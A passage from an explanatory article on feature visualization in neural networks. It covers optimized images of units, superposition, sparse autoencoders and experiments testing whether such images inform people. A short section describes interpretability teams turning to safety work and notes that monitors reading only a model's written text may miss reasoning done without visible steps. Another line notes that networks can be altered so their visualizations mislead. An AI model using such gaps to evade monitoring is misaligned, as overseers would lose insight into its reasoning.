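Photographs alone leave two explanations for 4e:55. It might respond to something cats and cars share, such as a pair of shiny round shapes that could be eyes or headlights, or it might respond to two unrelated things. The optimized images favoured the second explanation because they contained a complete cat's head with whiskers as well as the chrome and corners of a car. Whiskers wouldn't help activate a detector for shiny circles, and the search used no image generator that could have added them.

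But a single search might have found only the cat. A reader would then label the unit a cat detector and misinterpret every weight connected to it. Even with all the labels, the weights are hard to interpret, because a single weight between two units with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

The car detector, 4c:447, has strong weights to several channels in the next layer that seem mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues found no equally clean car detector in that layer. With only one picture per unit, the network would wrongly appear to treat cars as evidence of dogs.

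The team's explanation was superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over several units that also have other uses. Suppose two units respond to terriers and spaniels, and a car activates both:

| Image | Terrier unit | Spaniel unit |
|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 1 | 0 |
| Spaniel | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 |

The next layer can still separate all three. A unit that adds the two activations, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU gives 1 for the car and 0 for either dog. A unit that subtracts the spaniel activation from the terrier activation and applies ReLU gives 1 for the terrier and 0 for the others. Two units can therefore represent three features, but a terrier next to a spaniel would produce the same activations as a car. This works only if the features that share units rarely occur together.

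A layer with $n$ units has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. So large layers could store many more features than they have units, with little interference. In the car circuit, the network had a clean car detector and then mixed its output with other features, so an inability to tell cars from dogs can't explain the mixing. In 2020, it was still a conjecture that networks mix features to save units.

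### Microscope and the neurons in CLIP

OpenAI also published its optimized images in a free online collection called Microscope. It covered every important layer of eight or nine vision networks (the announcement gives both numbers), with a page for each unit. Making the images takes hundreds of hours on graphics processors, so few outsiders could have produced them all. Anyone who read that unit 4c:447 detected cars could now look at the unit and its inputs within seconds. The team credited this quick browsing with the discovery of the high-low frequency detectors. Because the collection included every unit in those layers, readers could also see units nobody would have picked for an article.

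The next network was CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found units in CLIP that respond to the same idea in several forms. The best known responds to photographs of spiders, the printed word "spider", and drawings and photographs of Spider-Man. The researchers compared this unit with the Halle Berry neuron in the human brain. According to the article's credits, they first noticed it in top-activating images, not in optimized ones.

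A single picture would describe such a unit poorly, so the researchers ran separate searches for each unit, steering them toward faces, printed text, logos, buildings, indoor scenes or nature. Because a "face" search is steered toward faces, the appearance of a face is not evidence about the unit. Which face appears, and its expression, are informative.

Goh and colleagues classified a random sample of 50 units from CLIP's last convolutional layer, using optimized images, top-activating images and responses to printed words. They judged 76 percent to be interpretable, 18 percent polysemantic and 6 percent neither. With only 50 units sampled, the true share of interpretable units could be anywhere from 64 to 88 percent. The researchers made these judgements themselves, and a unit that responds to many loosely related things can easily seem interpretable. Some polysemantic units had oddly linked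 meanings, such as one that responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

The labels did lead to testable predictions. One unit responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs, so if CLIP relied on that unit, adding dollar signs to a photograph should make the network classify it as a piggy bank. The researchers printed dollar signs over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and a classifier built on CLIP changed its output to "piggy bank" for 36 percent of them. Printing "trash" produced "waste container" for 95 percent. These results depended mainly on knowing which words a unit responds to, so the optimized images may have contributed little.

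Labelling units also missed some of what CLIP had learned. OpenAI's researchers reported that the network often recognized photographs taken in San Francisco, but they found no unit for the city and no obvious combination of units such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the information lay in some other direction or in a more complex structure.

They also had trouble making optimized images for the largest CLIP networks, and didn't know why.

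### From units to learned directions

Superposition implied that many features might not match any unit, which made it more urgent to find which directions are meaningful. Anthropic, which Olah had helped found, took up the problem in 2022 in a series of articles called the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. One article studied superposition in networks small enough to understand completely. Another described changing a network's nonlinear function so that more of its units seemed to have a single meaning.

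Researchers then began to use sparse autoencoders to find directions automatically. In the usual version, the autoencoder turns a layer's activations $a$ into a longer list $f$, then reconstructs the activations from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Training reduces $\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$. The first term penalizes poor reconstructions, and the second keeps most of the numbers in $f$ at zero. In the example with dogs and cars, $f$ could have three numbers, one for each kind of image, although the layer has only two units.

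Gorton (2024) applied this method to GoogLeNet, using up to eight times as many features as the layer had channels. Some channels that had seemed uninterpretable turned out to contribute to interpretable features. The autoencoder also found curve detectors that filled gaps between the angles of the original ten. This supports the claim that features are directions, but it also means that the team had missed some members of even its best-studied family by looking only at single channels.

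Vision researchers still optimize images for both units and directions. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports that older methods, including the Fourier approach, often fill their images with repeated patterns when applied to newer networks. Its method collects real images, such as the patches that activate a unit most, and adjusts a new image until its activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution. This replaces the goal of maximizing an activation, so an image full of wheels no longer scores well if few positions in the real patches activate a wheel channel.

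The new image could reproduce irrelevant details that the real patches share, such as grass around a beak. To reduce this risk, Görgün and colleagues weight each activation by an estimate of how much it matters to the chosen unit. The image therefore depends on that estimate as well as on the selection of patches.

### Words instead of pictures

Optimized inputs are harder to produce for language models, because text can't change by a small amount the way a pixel can. Goh and colleagues had already run into this problem when they searched for captions that matched CLIP's units. For a unit they called "shocked", the search produced "omg! ftheshockedcofphie", which was among the examples they had picked from a set of 28.

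Researchers have mostly used real text instead, and increasingly have a language model describe it. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe what neurons in the much older GPT-2 respond to, as Willison noted in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. A description is easier to search and compare than a picture, but it can be just as incomplete if the examples it is based on cover only one of a neuron's meanings.

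Other methods translate a model's activations into words directly. The Jacobian lens uses gradients, as activation maximization does, but doesn't search for an input. It averages how sensitive later activations are to earlier ones over many pieces of text, and uses the result to read out which words an intermediate layer represents. Some texts add noise to the average, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar activations, computing an average for each group and mostly discarding the groups that give poor results. Their version also filters out spurious words afterwards. As with the priors for optimized images, a cleaner result could partly reflect the filter, so they tested whether their lens recovers intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. It did so more reliably than the original.

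Sparse autoencoders also remain in use, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in another *Circuits Updates*, describe them as a valuable tool. But the larger aim of *Zoom In*, to understand a network completely by studying its features and the weights between them, has become less of a priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems more directly relevant to the safety of advanced AI.

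A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, toward safety work that could be useful immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss something. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such translations, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

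## Visual plausibility as the standard of judgement

The researchers who made these images wanted to learn what networks compute. Erhan and colleagues, for instance, wanted to understand "the nature of the functions learned by the network", one of the stated hopes collected in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). Most groups judged an image mainly by whether people could recognize something in it, but a recognizable image can still misrepresent what a unit computes.

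### What each group accepted as evidence

Erhan and colleagues admitted in 2009 that "we do not have an objective measure" for comparing their three methods. They also warned that "appearances can be deceiving", because ugly first-layer filters had nearly led them to dismiss a network they later thought well of. But another set of pictures, from the layers above, changed their minds.

Yosinski and colleagues (2015) described their main images of units as "hand picked to showcase the diversity and interpretability of the visualizations". Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues wrote in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks* (2016) that there is "no way to rigorously measure human-interpretability". They considered interpretable images "the true goal of activation maximization", so they chose the settings that "produced the highest quality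 images".

| Case | What they showed | How they chose examples and settings | Checks beyond looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erhan and colleagues, 2009 | 36 or 144 units per layer | Highest activation from nine starts | Agreement between starts; responses of other units |
| Le and colleagues, 2012 | One optimized image per chosen unit, plus top test images | Units with the best accuracy on labelled images | Baselines; retraining without faces; moved, scaled and turned faces |
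| Zeiler and Fergus, 2013 | Nine projections per channel | Random channels, strongest activations | Covering parts of photographs |
| Simonyan and colleagues, 2013 | Several class images | No stated rule for the classes | None for the class images |
| Yosinski and colleagues, 2015 | Selected units, plus every convolutional channel | Four settings out of 300, by eye | Live video |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2016 | Output and hidden units of several networks | Best-looking settings | Networks trained on altered photographs; shuffled video |
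| Google, 2017 | Every channel of GoogLeNet | Partly by eye | Comparison with real photographs |
| OpenAI, 2020–2021 | Ten curve detectors | A deliberately easy case | Drawn curves; hand-set weights |

Le and colleagues already knew that the face unit was 81.7 percent accurate when they made the optimized image to "verify" that the unit's best input was a face. They probably would not have given up on such an accurate unit if the image had been a smudge, so the image could support their case with little risk of weakening it. Zeiler and Fergus, by contrast, used a measurement, the occlusion test, to validate their pictures.

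In one paper, Simonyan and colleagues judged their results both by appearance and by measured error. Besides class images, they made saliency maps, which mark the pixels of a photograph that most affect a class score. They showed these maps for randomly selected photographs and used them to locate objects in an ImageNet contest. Their error was 46.4 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner, whose system had learned from marked object positions.

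The class images had no such test. When the group maximized the class probability instead of the score, the results were "not visually prominent", which they took as "confirming our intuition" that the search was lowering the other classes' scores. But a very small gradient could have produced similar results, so the images alone don't show why the search went wrong.

### Reasons to judge by eye

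In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues justify priors by arguing that the images are for people, so an image that nobody can interpret has failed, however strongly it excites the unit. Noise that a network classifies as a bell pepper doesn't help anyone work out what the "bell pepper" unit responds to. Researchers couldn't judge the images by activation instead, because fooling images also produce high activations and the 2016 experiments found no correlation between activation and recognizability.

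A picture can also be useful for suggesting an idea that other experiments can test. For example, the jerky videos that the Wyoming and Freiburg researchers synthesized led them to test whether a network ignored frame order. Leavitt and Morcos (*Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, 2020) criticize this whole family of methods but accept this use. They write that, other things being equal, an intuitive method is better than an unintuitive one.

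The field also had no agreed measure to use instead. Network dissection was introduced only in 2017, and Hadji and Wildes criticize its dependence on the concepts in its dataset. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) summed up the usual approach to interpretability as "you'll know it when you see it". They accepted this as a first test, since people are the right judges of whether a method is understandable, but objected that it can't show which of two methods is better or whether a method will work elsewhere.

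Some evidence suggests that plausibility reflects the network. Nguyen and colleagues used the same generator to make pictures at many points during a classifier's training. The pictures became clearer as accuracy rose over the first 200,000 updates. Pictures for the "swimming trunks" unit at first showed people against a blue ocean, and showed the trunks themselves only after about 300,000 updates.

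The group also trained two networks on 10 and 25 percent of the photographs. They reached 20.2 and 31.5 percent accuracy respectively on new photographs, and the pictures generated for them were worse than those for a network with 57.4 percent accuracy. The same generator was used for all three networks, so the differences must have come from the classifiers.

However, the researchers judged clarity by eye here too, and the pattern didn't hold for individual classes. Even the classes the network recognized least accurately had "beautiful and recognizable" pictures. The researchers blamed the low accuracy on pairs of very similar classes. Their pictures for Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable, so an excellent picture for one elephant unit may leave out whatever distinguishes that unit from the other.

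### A prior can improve the picture without improving its accuracy

Most of the searches maximize $a(x) - R(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation for image $x$ and $R(x)$ is a penalty on implausible images. If a change $d$ leaves the activation the same, so that $a(x + d) = a(x)$, it still increases this quantity when $R(x + d)$ is lower than $R(x)$. The penalty alone therefore determines every detail that does not affect the activation.

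For example, suppose a unit responds only to the first of two pixels, so $a = x_1$. Pixel values can't exceed 1, and the prior penalizes $(x_1 - x_2)^2$. The best image is (1, 1), a smooth bright patch, and a viewer might conclude that the unit detects patches two pixels wide. Without the prior, the second pixel would keep its random starting value. The resulting image looks worse but is just as accurate, because the second pixel is uninformative in both images.

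In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) thought images made by raising activations could give clues to what a network has learned, but warned more generally that explanations produced after training could be "misleading but plausible", especially those "optimized to placate subjective demands".

Lipton was warning about more than pictures of units. One of his examples is a program trained to reproduce human players' explanations, which may not describe how the game-playing system makes its decisions. Still, the warning fits activation maximization unusually well, because the prior pushes the image toward a natural look and researchers then adjust the settings for the same purpose.

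### Choosing by eye favours what the viewer expects

Leavitt and Morcos write that visual inspection invites cherry-picking, intentional or not, and can act as "a Rorschach test for a researcher", in which people see what they already believe. It also gives researchers more of what psychologists call researcher degrees of freedom, choices in an analysis that can lead to the result they want.

Readers who see only the best image can't judge it without knowing how many others the researchers rejected. Suppose an unsuccessful search still has a 2 percent chance of producing an image that looks like a dog. Over 300 such searches, we would expect about six of these images, and the chance of getting at least one is 99.8 percent.

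Yosinski and colleagues used their 300 trials to find settings for whole layers, not a lucky image for each unit. They selected the class images individually, but they also released nine images for every unit.

In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues compared seven methods on classes they describe as "not cherry-picked". But they had to use classes for which earlier papers had published images, so any selection in those papers could have carried over into the comparison.

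### An ugly picture can be the accurate one

When Nguyen and colleagues trained units on blurred or cut-up photographs, the accurate pictures of those units were washed-out or scrambled. Someone choosing by appearance would have preferred a picture of a sharp, intact bird. Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can use patterns that people can't see, so an accurate picture of an ordinary unit that responds to such patterns might look like noise.

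In the survey, Nguyen and colleagues write that the generator should be able to "faithfully portray" what a network has learned, whether or not people can recognize it. Choosing settings by image quality works against that aim. But an ugly picture isn't necessarily accurate, since strides and pooling also produce fine-grained patterns.

An example that Leavitt and Morcos take from Huszár shows that a tidy picture can be badly misleading. Suppose a unit responds to random noise, and its activation measures how probable an image is as noise. Each of the image's 150,528 values comes from a bell curve centred on mid-grey, which we count as zero. The most probable image is plain grey, so activation maximization produces a grey square with a norm of 0. But nearly all noise images have a norm close to $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ and look like television static, which nobody would guess from a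 grey square.

### How well the criticism fits these papers

Leavitt and Morcos cite most of the papers in the table as examples of claims based solely on visualization or other qualitative evidence. This description fits Simonyan and colleagues' class images, but not some of the other work. Results from Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion test and from the networks trained on altered photographs could have contradicted what the pictures seemed to show.

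Leavitt and Morcos make a stronger case about three assumptions that pictures of units encourage: that the picture represents the unit's behaviour, that the unit handles a distinct part of the task, and that it is typical of the network. Even a perfect picture would support only the first. In other experiments, they had penalized networks during training for having units that respond very differently to different classes. The networks largely kept their accuracy without such units, and some became more accurate. A unit with a clear picture of one class may therefore matter little to the network's performance.

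Hadji and Wildes had made a similar complaint in 2018. They wrote that interpreting these images is subjective and typically relies on visual inspection by the researchers who developed the method. They called for a metric and for benchmarks that use networks trained under the same conditions.

### What a better standard would have to predict

Asking more people which picture they prefer measures plausibility more carefully, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Mahendran and Vedaldi asked 13 participants, and Doshi-Velez and Kim describe this kind of vote as a "basic face-validity test made quantitative".

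They also suggest harder tasks. In one, a person sees an explanation and a new input and has to predict the system's output. In another, the person also sees the output and has to say how the input must change to produce a different output. If the explanation is a picture of a unit, the output would be the unit's activation.

Consider the picture of the "lawn mower" unit, which contains grass. If the grass is there because the unit responds to it, we can make several predictions:

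- Replacing the grass in a new photograph with gravel lowers the unit's activation, and replacing an equally large area of sky lowers it less.
- Photographs that contain nothing shown in the picture rarely excite the unit strongly.
- Grass still appears when the researchers use a different prior, but it is rare in pictures of unrelated units made with the same prior.
- Switching off the channels that respond to grass lowers the lawn mower score more for mowers on lawns than for mowers on bare floors.

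Any of these predictions could fail, no matter how good the picture looks. The second would fail for a unit that also responds to something the picture doesn't show.

Leavitt and Morcos ask for predictions of this kind. They consider it a weak result to show that a unit has an optimal input, or that this input looks a certain way, because neither result reveals much about how the network works. Their example of a strong hypothesis is that the network depends on units that respond to curves. If so, switching these units off should reduce its accuracy on round objects, and switching off the most selective ones should reduce it most. A rival hypothesis is that the network relies more on curve information spread over many units. In that case, removing the combined direction across those units should reduce accuracy more than removing single units.

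The predictions also need a baseline. People who see a unit's picture should predict its activations better than people who see another unit's picture. To justify optimizing an image, the first group should also do better than people who see the unit's top-activating photographs. Leavitt and Morcos complain that many researchers design explanations for people but never test those explanations on people in controlled experiments.

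*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies Leavitt and Morcos's standard to newer work. It finds that research on causes and mechanisms seems to meet the standard better, because researchers there more often state falsifiable hypotheses. To help find faults in a network, such a hypothesis needs a unit with a stable causal role, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure. The limitations of current causal methods make these conditions hard to meet.

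## Tests of whether the images inform or mislead

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people who have seen pictures of a channel can predict how it responds to new photographs. They studied GoogLeNet and believed theirs was the first such test for a network's hidden layers. They compared images optimized using Google's 2017 method with the photographs that activated each channel most.

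### Choosing between two photographs

Each question showed two photographs, one that strongly activated a channel and one from the opposite end of the channel's range. Participants had to pick the one that strongly activated it. The screen also showed nine reference images with very high activations and nine with very low ones, either all optimized images or all photographs. After each answer, participants learned whether they were right.

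In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82 percent of the time with optimized images and 92 percent of the time with photographs. Without any reference images, they were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. With photographs they were also more confident and gave their correct answers 3.7 seconds sooner on average. So the optimized images did inform people, but photographs informed them better. This surprised the researchers, who had included the photographs only as a baseline.

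A second experiment with 23 people varied the number and kind of reference images. Participants were more accurate with photographs in every version. With one strongly activating image, accuracy was 73 percent for a photograph and 64 percent for an optimized image. With all 18 reference images, accuracy was 91 percent for photographs and 72 percent for optimized images. Participants who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't.

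In the first experiment, the researchers also compared randomly chosen channels with channels picked, mostly by the Google team, for their clear pictures. The picked channels gave slightly higher accuracy, but the difference wasn't significant. This is some evidence that the published pictures weren't much more informative than the rest, at least for this task.

One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the questions were about photographs too. Borowski and colleagues replied that these pictures are meant to explain how a network responds to natural images. That answers the general objection well, but people can also match photographs without knowing what the channel detects. For example, someone who mistakes OpenAI's best-studied curve detector for a clock detector will still choose correctly if one of the two photographs shows a clock.

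### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

The main argument for optimized images was that they separate what causes a response from what only occurs alongside it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which this should help. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel of GoogLeNet and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered in a plain colour. One copy had the square where it lowered the activation most, and the other had it where the activation fell least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Recognizing the object in the photograph doesn't help, because both copies show the same object.

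Fifty crowdworkers answered 18 such questions for each kind of reference image. The researchers also calculated how well some simple rules would do without reference images.

| Reference images or rule | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| No reference images | 60 |
| Optimized images | 67 |
| Photographs, alone or with all but one patch blurred | 66–67 |
| Five photographs and four optimized images | 66–67 |
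| Rule: choose the copy that hides less of the main object | 63 |
| Rule: choose the copy whose square covers the plainer area | 63 |

All four kinds of reference images were significantly better than none, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. The margins of error were 3 to 5 points, so optimized images could still have a small advantage over photographs. The experiment showed no sign of the large advantage we would expect if optimized images isolated causes much better than photographs do.

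In this task, photographs and optimized images together helped no more than either kind alone, although OpenAI's circuits team considered the combination strong evidence of what a unit does.

Photographs also helped little in this task. People who saw them scored only about 7 points higher than people who saw no reference images, whereas people had reached 92 percent with photographs in the earlier task. The tasks differ in other ways, but the small gain suggests that many of the earlier correct answers came from matching whole scenes.

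Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed square is crude, since it may not fit the part of the photograph that drives the channel. People tended to do better when the channel's activations for the two copies differed more. If the activations were nearly the same, even a perfect picture of the channel wouldn't have helped much.

### Newer networks and harder questions

Larger networks might have clearer units because they have more room to give each feature its own unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, reusing the two-photograph task. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to the much newer ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some had been trained on 400 million images instead of ImageNet's roughly one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses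 about 767 units, and about 76,000 of these passed every quality check.

With photographs as reference images, people answered correctly about 80 percent of the time for every network, and none of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet. Optimized images helped less than photographs for every network, and they tended to help less for networks that classified ImageNet more accurately.

The experiment also included an adversarially trained ResNet-50. People did significantly better with its optimized images than with those of the ordinary ResNet-50. Earlier work had found that adversarial training produces more recognizable pictures, and this result shows that they are also more informative. Photographs were still much more helpful.

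The earlier questions all used photographs from the extreme ends of a unit's activation range. For two of the networks, the researchers made the questions slightly harder by using photographs from the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more strongly than 99 percent of photographs do. But accuracy fell almost to chance with optimized images and also fell sharply with photographs.

People had therefore learned something about a unit's most extreme responses but much less about its other strong ones. The researchers checked that the activations formed a single smooth peak, with no separate group of extreme values. This makes it less likely that the extreme photographs activate a unit for entirely different reasons than the other strongly activating ones, but doesn't rule this out, because photographs of different things can produce similar activations.

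### Extreme activations, settings and practice

The first experiments used extreme activations to give people the best chance of success. Borowski and colleagues warned that their results might not hold for less extreme photographs. The 2023 results suggest that more ordinary photographs would have made the optimized images seem less helpful.

The search settings are a better reason for caution. Borowski and colleagues tested only Google's method and pointed out that they could have tuned it separately for each layer. This objection is fairly weak for GoogLeNet, because the method had been developed largely on that network. It is stronger for the other networks in the 2023 comparison, where the researchers adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network but couldn't revisit every choice.

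The experiments may also understate what experts gain from long practice. In the occlusion task, participants typically took 4 to 9 seconds per question, whereas OpenAI's team spent months on ten curve detectors and checked their guesses with other methods. The experts in the second 2020 experiment knew about such networks in general but hadn't studied these particular channels. Two of the researchers who designed the occlusion task answered all its questions and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers. This suggests that understanding the task and trying hard make little difference, but it doesn't show how someone would do after months of working with the same channels.

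Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) more recently criticized the task with two photographs in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They kept the least activating reference photographs but replaced the most activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit. People should then have been right about half the time, but they were right 60.0 percent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, apparently because they could rule out the photograph that looked like the least activating ones.

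In the 2023 comparison, the ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and the transformer 80. The ResNet-50's score is 23 points above its new baseline and the transformer's is about 26 points above, so the transformer ranks higher by this measure. Elimination probably also raised the scores in Borowski and colleagues' main experiment, and it may have been easier with photographs. But it can't fully explain the advantage of photographs, because they also did better when people saw only strongly activating images.

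### Comparing activations layer by layer

Robert Geirhos, who had worked on the first two experiments, later led a test that needed no participants. If an optimized image explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. *Don't trust your eyes* compared optimized images for GoogLeNet's class outputs with photographs of the same classes, layer by layer.

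They measured how similarly two images ranked a layer's activations from lowest to highest, then put the result on a scale set by photographs:

$$\frac{s_{\mathrm{opt}} - s_{\mathrm{diff}}}{s_{\mathrm{same}} - s_{\mathrm{diff}}}.$$

Here $s_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is the similarity between a class's optimized images and its photographs, $s_{\mathrm{same}}$ is that between two photographs of the same class, and $s_{\mathrm{diff}}$ is that between photographs of different classes. With invented values of 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30, the result is 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1. A value of 1 means that an optimized cat image is as similar to a cat photograph as another cat photograph is, and a value of 0 means that it is no more similar than an airplane photograph is.

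The values were close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and his co-authors concluded that optimized images don't explain how the network processes natural ones. They didn't expect the earliest layers to match, since an optimized image can have unusual colours and fine patterns, but the mismatch continued into layers thought to detect parts of objects.

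The conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because photographs of a class also share things that don't matter to its output unit. Most photographs of airplanes show sky, so an optimized image that correctly left out the sky would seem less similar to them, even though leaving out such things is supposed to be the method's advantage. Cutting airplanes out of photographs and placing them on a plain background would help settle this. If those images also scored near 0 in the middle layers, the test would be too strict. The test also covers only class outputs, so it provides no direct evidence about pictures of hidden units.

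The same researchers showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimized images are misleading while it classifies photographs almost as well as before.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

*Don't trust your eyes* also includes a proof about when an optimized image is guaranteed to help predict a unit's behaviour. The proof treats a unit as a function $f$ from images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to activations between 0 and 1. It assumes that the search for optimized images works perfectly. The user sees the images with the highest and lowest activations, $x_{\max}$ and $x_{\min}$, and knows both activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The user applies some rule $D$ to predict the activation for every other image.

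One rule is always available: predict the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ for every image. Its error is never more than half the range. The theorem states that no rule is guaranteed to do better. For any neural network unit $f$ and any rule $D$, there is another unit $f'$ with the same two images and the same two activations for which

$$\sup_x |f'(x) - D(x)| \ge \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2},$$

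where the left side is the largest error over all possible images. A second theorem gives the same answer for an easier question, whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Even a weighted sum of two pixels can cause this problem. Suppose one unit computes $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and another $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$. Both have their minimum of 0 at the image (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), so their pictures are identical. But for the image (1, 0), the first unit gives 0.9 and the second 0.1.

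This example depends on limiting each pixel separately. With the Montreal group's fixed norm, each unit's picture would match its weights, so the two pictures would differ. But a fixed norm doesn't solve the problem for more complicated units, because their activations can still vary in many ways away from the maximum.

The proof also covers networks trained to minimize their error on a dataset. A guarantee is possible if the function is constant, or if it is a straight line and the image is a single number. For the easier question, a guarantee is also possible if the activation is known to change only very slowly as the image changes. Adversarial examples suggest that ordinary networks are far from meeting that condition.

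These worst-case theorems show that every rule fails badly on some unit, but that unit may be nothing like the ones found in practice. The largest error may also occur for an image that no camera would take. People also know what photographs look like and may have seen several pictures of the unit. The theorems are therefore compatible with the 82 percent accuracy in the first experiment. The same reasoning applies to top-activating photographs, which also show only the extremes.

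The paper recommends using optimized images to explore a network rather than to confirm a claim about it, and combining them with other methods, including photographs.

### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

Other researchers responded by trying to make better pictures. Google's method had worked poorly on some newer networks, including vision transformers. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that the pictures it produced for one transformer contained far more fine patterns than photographs do. Google's Fourier coordinates make coarse patterns easier to build up, but they don't stop fine ones from growing.

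The new method, MACO, does. As in Google's method, an image is a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of photographs and searches only over the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \underset{\varphi}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big].$$

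Here $r$ holds the fixed magnitudes, $\varphi$ holds the phases, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves up into an image, and $a$ is the unit's activation. The random change $\tau$ crops the image and adds noise.

Suppose a row of four pixels contains one wave of strength 1, and a unit has weights (0, 1, 0, −1). If the wave's peak falls on the first pixel, the row is (1, 0, −1, 0) and the activation is 0. Moving the wave one pixel to the right gives (0, 1, 0, −1) and an activation of 2. A search that could also change magnitudes would then keep strengthening the wave, but MACO keeps the strength at 1, so the activation cannot exceed 2.

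The Montreal group had fixed the norm of the whole image. Fixing the magnitudes does this too, and also fixes how much of the norm comes from coarse patterns and how much from fine ones. The search can still produce images of many different things, because phase matters more than magnitude for recognizing objects. It doesn't use an image generator, which could itself add objects to the image.

But magnitudes averaged over photographs are still a prior, and they may rule out the preferred image of a unit that responds best to fine mesh or a nearly blank sky. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may sometimes need to depart from the magnitudes of natural images.

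### Scores for pictures

Fel and colleagues proposed three scores for pictures of class outputs:

- **Plausibility** measures how far a picture is from photographs of its class in the network's inner layers.
- **FID** (Fréchet inception distance) compares a whole set of pictures with a set of photographs, using another network's features.
- **Transferability** is the share of pictures that other classifiers assign to the intended class.

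MACO beat Google's method on all three scores for each of the three networks tested. The FID improvements were small. For one transformer, for example, FID fell from 257.81 to 241.68 (lower is better). Transferability improved much more. Six other classifiers recognized 48 to 84 percent of the MACO pictures made from that transformer, compared with 25 to 62 percent for Google's method.

None of these scores directly measures how well a picture describes a unit. An ordinary photograph of a shark would score very well on all three without containing any information about the network's "shark" unit. Transferability also doesn't prove that a picture is recognizable, since adversarial examples and fooling images often work on several classifiers.

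The researchers also removed parts of MACO to see what each contributed. Without the random cropping and noise, the pictures became less plausible, but the class score more than doubled, from about 5 to 11.7. So the more natural pictures were weaker stimuli, and someone choosing by plausibility alone would miss this.

They also ran the occlusion task with 174 people, using class outputs from three networks. People did significantly better with MACO pictures than with pictures from Google's method, which weren't significantly better than no pictures. This result independently supports the doubts about Google's method, since the earlier results came from one group of researchers and their collaborators. It is also better evidence for MACO than the scores. However, the experiment didn't include photographs, so it can't show whether MACO overcomes their advantage.

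### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

VITAL, a method by Görgün and colleagues, uses real images more directly. It matches the activations that reference photographs produce in each channel, regardless of where in the image those activations occur.

Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 1, 4 and 2 at four positions in the new image, and 0, 3, 0 and 1 in a reference photograph. The program sorts both lists and pairs values of the same rank, so the targets for the four positions are 3, 0, 1 and 0. The average squared difference is (4 + 1 + 9 + 4) / 4 = 4.5, and the search changes the image to reduce this average.

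Görgün and colleagues compared class images for a ResNet50. They included DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses feature statistics but maximizes the class score directly. The table shows how often the ResNet50 and a separate CLIP network assigned the images to the intended class.

| Method | ResNet50 (percent) | CLIP (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Fourier method | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 |
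| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 |
| Real photographs | not reported | 69.1 |

VITAL's 99.9 percent is less impressive than it looks, because a ResNet50 computes its class scores from the average activation of each channel in its last convolutional layer. If an image's averages match those of shark photographs, the network will almost automatically classify it as a shark. The CLIP result is better evidence that the images are recognizable, but some of their recognizability comes from the 50 reference photographs of each class.

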